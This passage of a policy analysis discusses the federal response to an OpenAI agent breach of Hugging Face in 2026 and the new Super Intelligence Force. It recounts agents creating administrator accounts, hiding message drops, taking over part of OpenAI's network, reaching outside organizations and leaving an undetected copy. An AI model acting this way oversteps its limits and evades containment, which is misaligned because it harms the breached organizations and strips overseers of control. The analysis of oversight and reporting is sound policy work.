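**Warning other targets.** From July 20, OpenAI had lists of the accounts and credentials that its agents had used. It contacted the owners one at a time, and the number of organizations involved kept growing for two months. CISA could have spread a broad warning much faster, without naming the victims, and the State Department or intelligence agencies could have reached foreign governments. David Weston of Microsoft told Nextgov/FCW, in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026),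 that the defense against such attacks still depends mainly on basic security. The warning would need details that recipients could act on, such as which passwords had been stolen, because the operators of a government website could do little with the news that AI agents are dangerous.

An order to halt the test would have added very little in July. OpenAI was already stopping the test before it knew about the link to Hugging Face, and officials would have needed more than five and a half hours to understand the situation and write an order. An order could have made a real difference earlier, on June 27, when on-call staff let the test continue. But no outsider knew about the alarm, so a command would have needed an inspector inside the company or an automatic report to learn of it.

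OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down everything running on the family of research models. Six days later, it found another version and shut that down too. Nothing suggests that this version did any harm. But OpenAI missed it at first even though its staff had full access to their own systems, no reason to hide a copy and enormous public pressure to find them all. An outside examiner with a list of every copy might have found it sooner.

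### Should the developer judge its own containment?

The main argument for leaving containment to the developer is that it can act faster and knows its own systems. Within the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 places where the agents had been leaving messages. Federal officials could not have done this, because they did not know the network. Like BP in 2010, the company controlled the equipment and understood it best. OpenAI also told the public about its role within a day of discovering it, and later published a 37-page technical report that disclosed embarrassing mistakes it had made.

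The argument against is that OpenAI repeatedly misjudged whether it had fixed the problem. After the July 5 alarm, it rebuilt the damaged service, removed the agents' credentials and restarted its tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8. The whole Hugging Face breach followed from the decision to restart. A company that wants its research to continue may be too willing to believe that a repair worked.

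The outside review did not settle the question either. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days in total at OpenAI. METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But OpenAI limited the review to July 7–13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period ended six days before the alarm that led to the shutdown. The investigators therefore examined how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI had contained them.

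METR has since called for independent investigations with much deeper access to developers' records, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but said a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

The developer should probably stop its systems immediately, and somebody else should approve the restart. Stopping is urgent and needs people who know the network. If the restart were delayed by a few days, the developer would usually lose only some research time. CAISI could do the checking, with help from the NSA or a group such as METR, as long as it could see the developer's records and the developer did not decide what it could look at.

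A rule like this could backfire if every pause led to a federal review, because staff would have one more reason to let a test continue, as they did on June 27. It would be safer to require outside approval only after serious incidents, such as an agent reaching another organization's systems or gaining administrator access to the developer's own. The July 5 alarm would have qualified, since responders had found that the agents controlled part of OpenAI's network. A reviewer could then have questioned the restart before the agents reached Hugging Face.

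## The Super Intelligence Force, from October 2026

Less than three months after the Hugging Face breach, the federal government set up the Super Intelligence Force, a joint body led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. It is the closest thing the country has to a joint command for AI, but its main task so far is to write a report.

### An accord, an order and a social media post

The force followed two other White House actions in the same week, and it's easy to confuse the three.

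On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centers run many other developers' models, did not sign.

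That day, President Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. It keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now and gives the president's science and technology adviser 60 days to propose a new one. The order does not create the force, and it provides no new money or new powers over AI companies.

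Trump announced the force separately on October 4, in a social media post quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. No law or executive order seems to have created it, so he can easily change or abolish it, and it has no legal authority of its own over developers.

The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day clock, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its report is therefore due around February 12, 2027. The force was also set to last only 120 days, according to a White House account cited in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The administration can extend the force's work or move it to an agency. Otherwise, the force will last about four months, compared with more than 19 for Operation Warp Speed, and will no longer exist if an AI emergency occurs in March 2027.

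### Who is in charge

Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term and later served as a federal prosecutor in New York. He has three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.
- Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.
- Emil Michael is the Defense Department's chief technology officer.

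They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That could be an advantage in an emergency, because someone with authority over every department could settle disputes quickly. Other members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The investor David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

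None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, so CAISI, the national laboratories and CISA have no one at the top of the force. Their department heads may be among its other members, since the published lists are incomplete. The division of work shows the same gap:

| Work | Who leads it | Who already does something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from developers and the federal response | Michael | CISA for cyber incidents, CAISI for tests of models |
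| Critical infrastructure | Kupor | CISA |
| Law enforcement and consumer protection | Ferguson | The FTC and the Justice Department |
| Putting the accord into practice | Clayton and, at first, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross | CAISI, which has worked with developers under voluntary commitments |
| A study of AI risks | Sacks | CAISI, the Energy laboratories and the other members of TRAINS |

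Kupor is a strange choice for critical infrastructure. His agency could help the government quickly hire the AI experts it badly needs, but the agency has no particular knowledge of power grids or hospitals. Ferguson is much better suited to his own job.

Michael's role could be awkward for Anthropic. He negotiated for the Pentagon in the dispute over military use of Claude, and the government is still fighting the company in court. Anthropic would now send reports of its own failures to a system that Michael designed. A developer is more likely to call early if it isn't in a lawsuit with the person who answers.

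The force has more cyber expertise than the list of leaders suggests, because the NSA is both an intelligence agency and part of the Defense Department. But it lost one of its few cyber specialists when Trump removed Cairncross in November.

### What the charter asks for

Most of what is public about the charter comes from press reports, particularly in the Wall Street Journal. The charter requires the force to review AI risks and how companies now report breaches and hacks. The force must then recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The review covers finance, energy, transportation, agriculture, emergency services, water and biological threats. The force's report must also discuss civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm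 from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs, will write a separate study of cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last of these seems to be the closest that the force's published agenda comes to addressing loss of control.

Limiting the response to existing powers rules out much of what an emergency command would need, including any clear power to shut down a private data center. The force could still usefully work out which official would use which law in the first hours of each kind of emergency. Clayton's job includes making "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. That wording fits the criminal use of AI better than the accidental escape of an AI system. The government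 has not published any such plan.

### How it compares with Operation Warp Speed

| Feature | Operation Warp Speed | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Get vaccines developed, made and delivered | Keep the US ahead in AI, study the risks and coordinate agencies |
| Leadership | The health and defense secretaries, with a scientist and a general running the work | Clayton and three vice chairs |
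| Budget | At least $20 billion committed by mid-March 2021 | None disclosed |
| Operational staff | Officials from both departments, including 76 from Defense in September 2021 | None disclosed |
| Contracts | Defense contracting staff bought vaccines for HHS | No contracting power disclosed |
| Hold over companies | Purchase contracts and priority for supplies | A voluntary accord |
| Numerical target | 300 million doses | None disclosed |
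| Independent check | The FDA | Auditors hired by the companies |

The force looks more like a policy committee than a joint command. Its lack of staff may matter more than its lack of money. Its known members are senior people with other demanding jobs, and Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies. Nobody seems to be on duty overnight to respond if a developer reports an escape. The Defense Department could lend the force people and sign contracts for it, as it did for HHS, but no one has announced such a plan.

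Nobody gave the force a target, so it would be unfair to criticize it for missing one. But a reporting target would be easy to set. For example, the force could aim for developers to report 95% of serious incidents to it within 24 hours of discovering them, and an outside examiner could check the reports against the developers' own records. Australia waited 84 days to hear about the intrusion into its Medicare portal, so meeting even a modest target would be a big improvement.

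The force also aims both to keep the United States ahead in AI and to respond to dangerous models, and these aims could conflict. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", but in an emergency he might have to recommend switching off the model that had put the United States first. The people running Operation Warp Speed wanted vaccines quickly, but the FDA decided whether each one was good enough. The force has no equivalent body to judge whether a model is too dangerous, so its interest in American leadership could influence that judgment.

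The force did not prevent mixed messages during the November outages, when Clayton and two cabinet secretaries gave the public different impressions of what had happened. The government was more consistent on December 3. Members of the force and the six companies repeated an official assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The meeting was planned, so agreeing on a message was much easier than in November, when flights were grounded.

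### Should developers have to report incidents?

The force first warned developers in the week of its first meeting, after Anthropic's agents had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Its four leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the White House said no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, so it was unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

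Michael's committee is supposed to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". The usefulness of these warnings will depend on which incidents laboratories must report. People get around models' safeguards so often that requiring a report of every jailbreak could make the important cases hard to find. But a rule that covered only attacks on other organizations would have missed OpenAI's alarm of July 5, which concerned only its own network and came six days before the attack on Hugging Face.

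No reporting rule can make a company disclose what it hasn't noticed, so the system also has to pass victims' reports on to developers.

Clayton has used the phrase "cop on the beat" about AI and has shown interest in mandatory reporting. The charter reportedly asks whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their safeguards. There are two main ways to create one:

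- **Congress could pass a law.** The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act is one option. Congress could also protect companies that report quickly from being sued, but it may take too long to act.
- **The president could use the Defense Production Act.** President Biden's 2023 reporting rule relied on it. This route would be faster and would fit the charter's limit to existing powers, but critics could revive their legal objections to Biden's rule, and a later president could cancel the new one.

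Congress would be the better choice for a permanent system. The Defense Production Act could serve in the meantime, though Trump would have to restore something close to a rule he had abolished.

Whichever route it takes, the government should give developers one place to report, so that a company with a runaway agent doesn't have to work out which office to call first. The 2022 cyber reporting law sends reports to CISA, the proposed act would send them to Commerce, and the force is designing its own system under a Defense Department official.

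### The Justice Department's own task force

The Justice Department has set up another body with a similar name. Its Super Intelligence Task Force dates from a memorandum of October 13, although the department announced it only on November 5, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an analysis by a law firm. The attorney general or his designees lead it, and the FBI and the department's National Security Division are members. It has six functions:

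1. Organize the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI.
2. Stop different offices from getting in the way of each other's cases.
3. Recommend which cases should come first.
4. Act as the department's main contact for the Super Intelligence Force.
5. Absorb an AI task force that the department announced in January 2026, and coordinate civil lawsuits the department brings over AI.
6. Write guidance on prosecuting AI crimes and judging companies' compliance, and advise on legislation.

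This arrangement should unify authority inside the Justice Department. Clayton can deal with one contact more easily than with dozens of prosecutors' offices, and merging the January task force leaves one fewer body. It also gives the force a link to the FBI.

Across the government, though, it is one more group to coordinate. Ferguson's committee on law enforcement also includes the Justice Department, so two bodies could set priorities for the same cases. The task force can also ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or file charges. That could prevent confusion in a slow fraud case, but in an emergency the FBI should not have to wait for a committee.

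The memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies that break the law. This covers the theft of model weights well. An accidental escape would be covered only if the developer had done something unlawful, and the law on that is unsettled. The sixth function may therefore be the most useful. If the guidance told developers how prosecutors would treat a company that promptly reported a break-in by its own agent, the company's lawyers would have less reason to delay reporting it.

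The Defense Department has also renamed its AI office, one of the first members of TRAINS, but the change doesn't establish who would be in charge if that office, CAISI and the NSA disagreed about a model.

### Is a voluntary system enough?

The administration wants companies to take primary responsibility for managing AI risks. Trump argues that more regulation would hold the country back in its competition with China. Clayton says that being first will make it easier to deal with the dangers, and that oversight can develop through dialogue, as it has in other industries. He told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department will enforce the law if a company breaks it.

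Some evidence supports this approach. OpenAI shut down its own agents in July without being ordered to, and in June Anthropic withdrew two models within hours under an existing law. A detailed law written in 2026 could also be out of date a year later.

The argument about being first is weaker. It makes sense for threats from a rival country's AI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a leading American company. Being ahead of China doesn't stop a developer from losing control of its own system, and the pressure to stay ahead could make the developer less willing to pause.

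Clayton's examples also don't support a purely voluntary system. He has pointed to the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Their dialogue with companies works partly because they have legal authority. Public companies must disclose certain information and have their accounts audited, and bank examiners can demand a bank's records. An AI developer that refused a request from Clayton would not clearly be breaking any law.

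Democratic representatives have made related criticisms. Lori Trahan said the force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Trahan's point is a good one because the force may expire in February. Operation Warp Speed had no founding law either, but it could spend billions of dollars that Congress had approved for the pandemic.

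The accord has at least begun to produce deadlines. At the December 3 meeting, the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for their internal controls by December 31, 2026. The controls are supposed to stop models from accessing other systems "in unexpected ways", which is what went wrong in July. Minimum standards for the controls should be in place by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

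A competent auditor could catch some serious mistakes. An auditor could have asked, for instance, why OpenAI wasn't monitoring its models' reasoning during the July tests. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, and OpenAI limited what METR could examine after the breach. The force could make the audits more useful by asking every company to give CAISI the full results, including any failures, before its own report is due in February.
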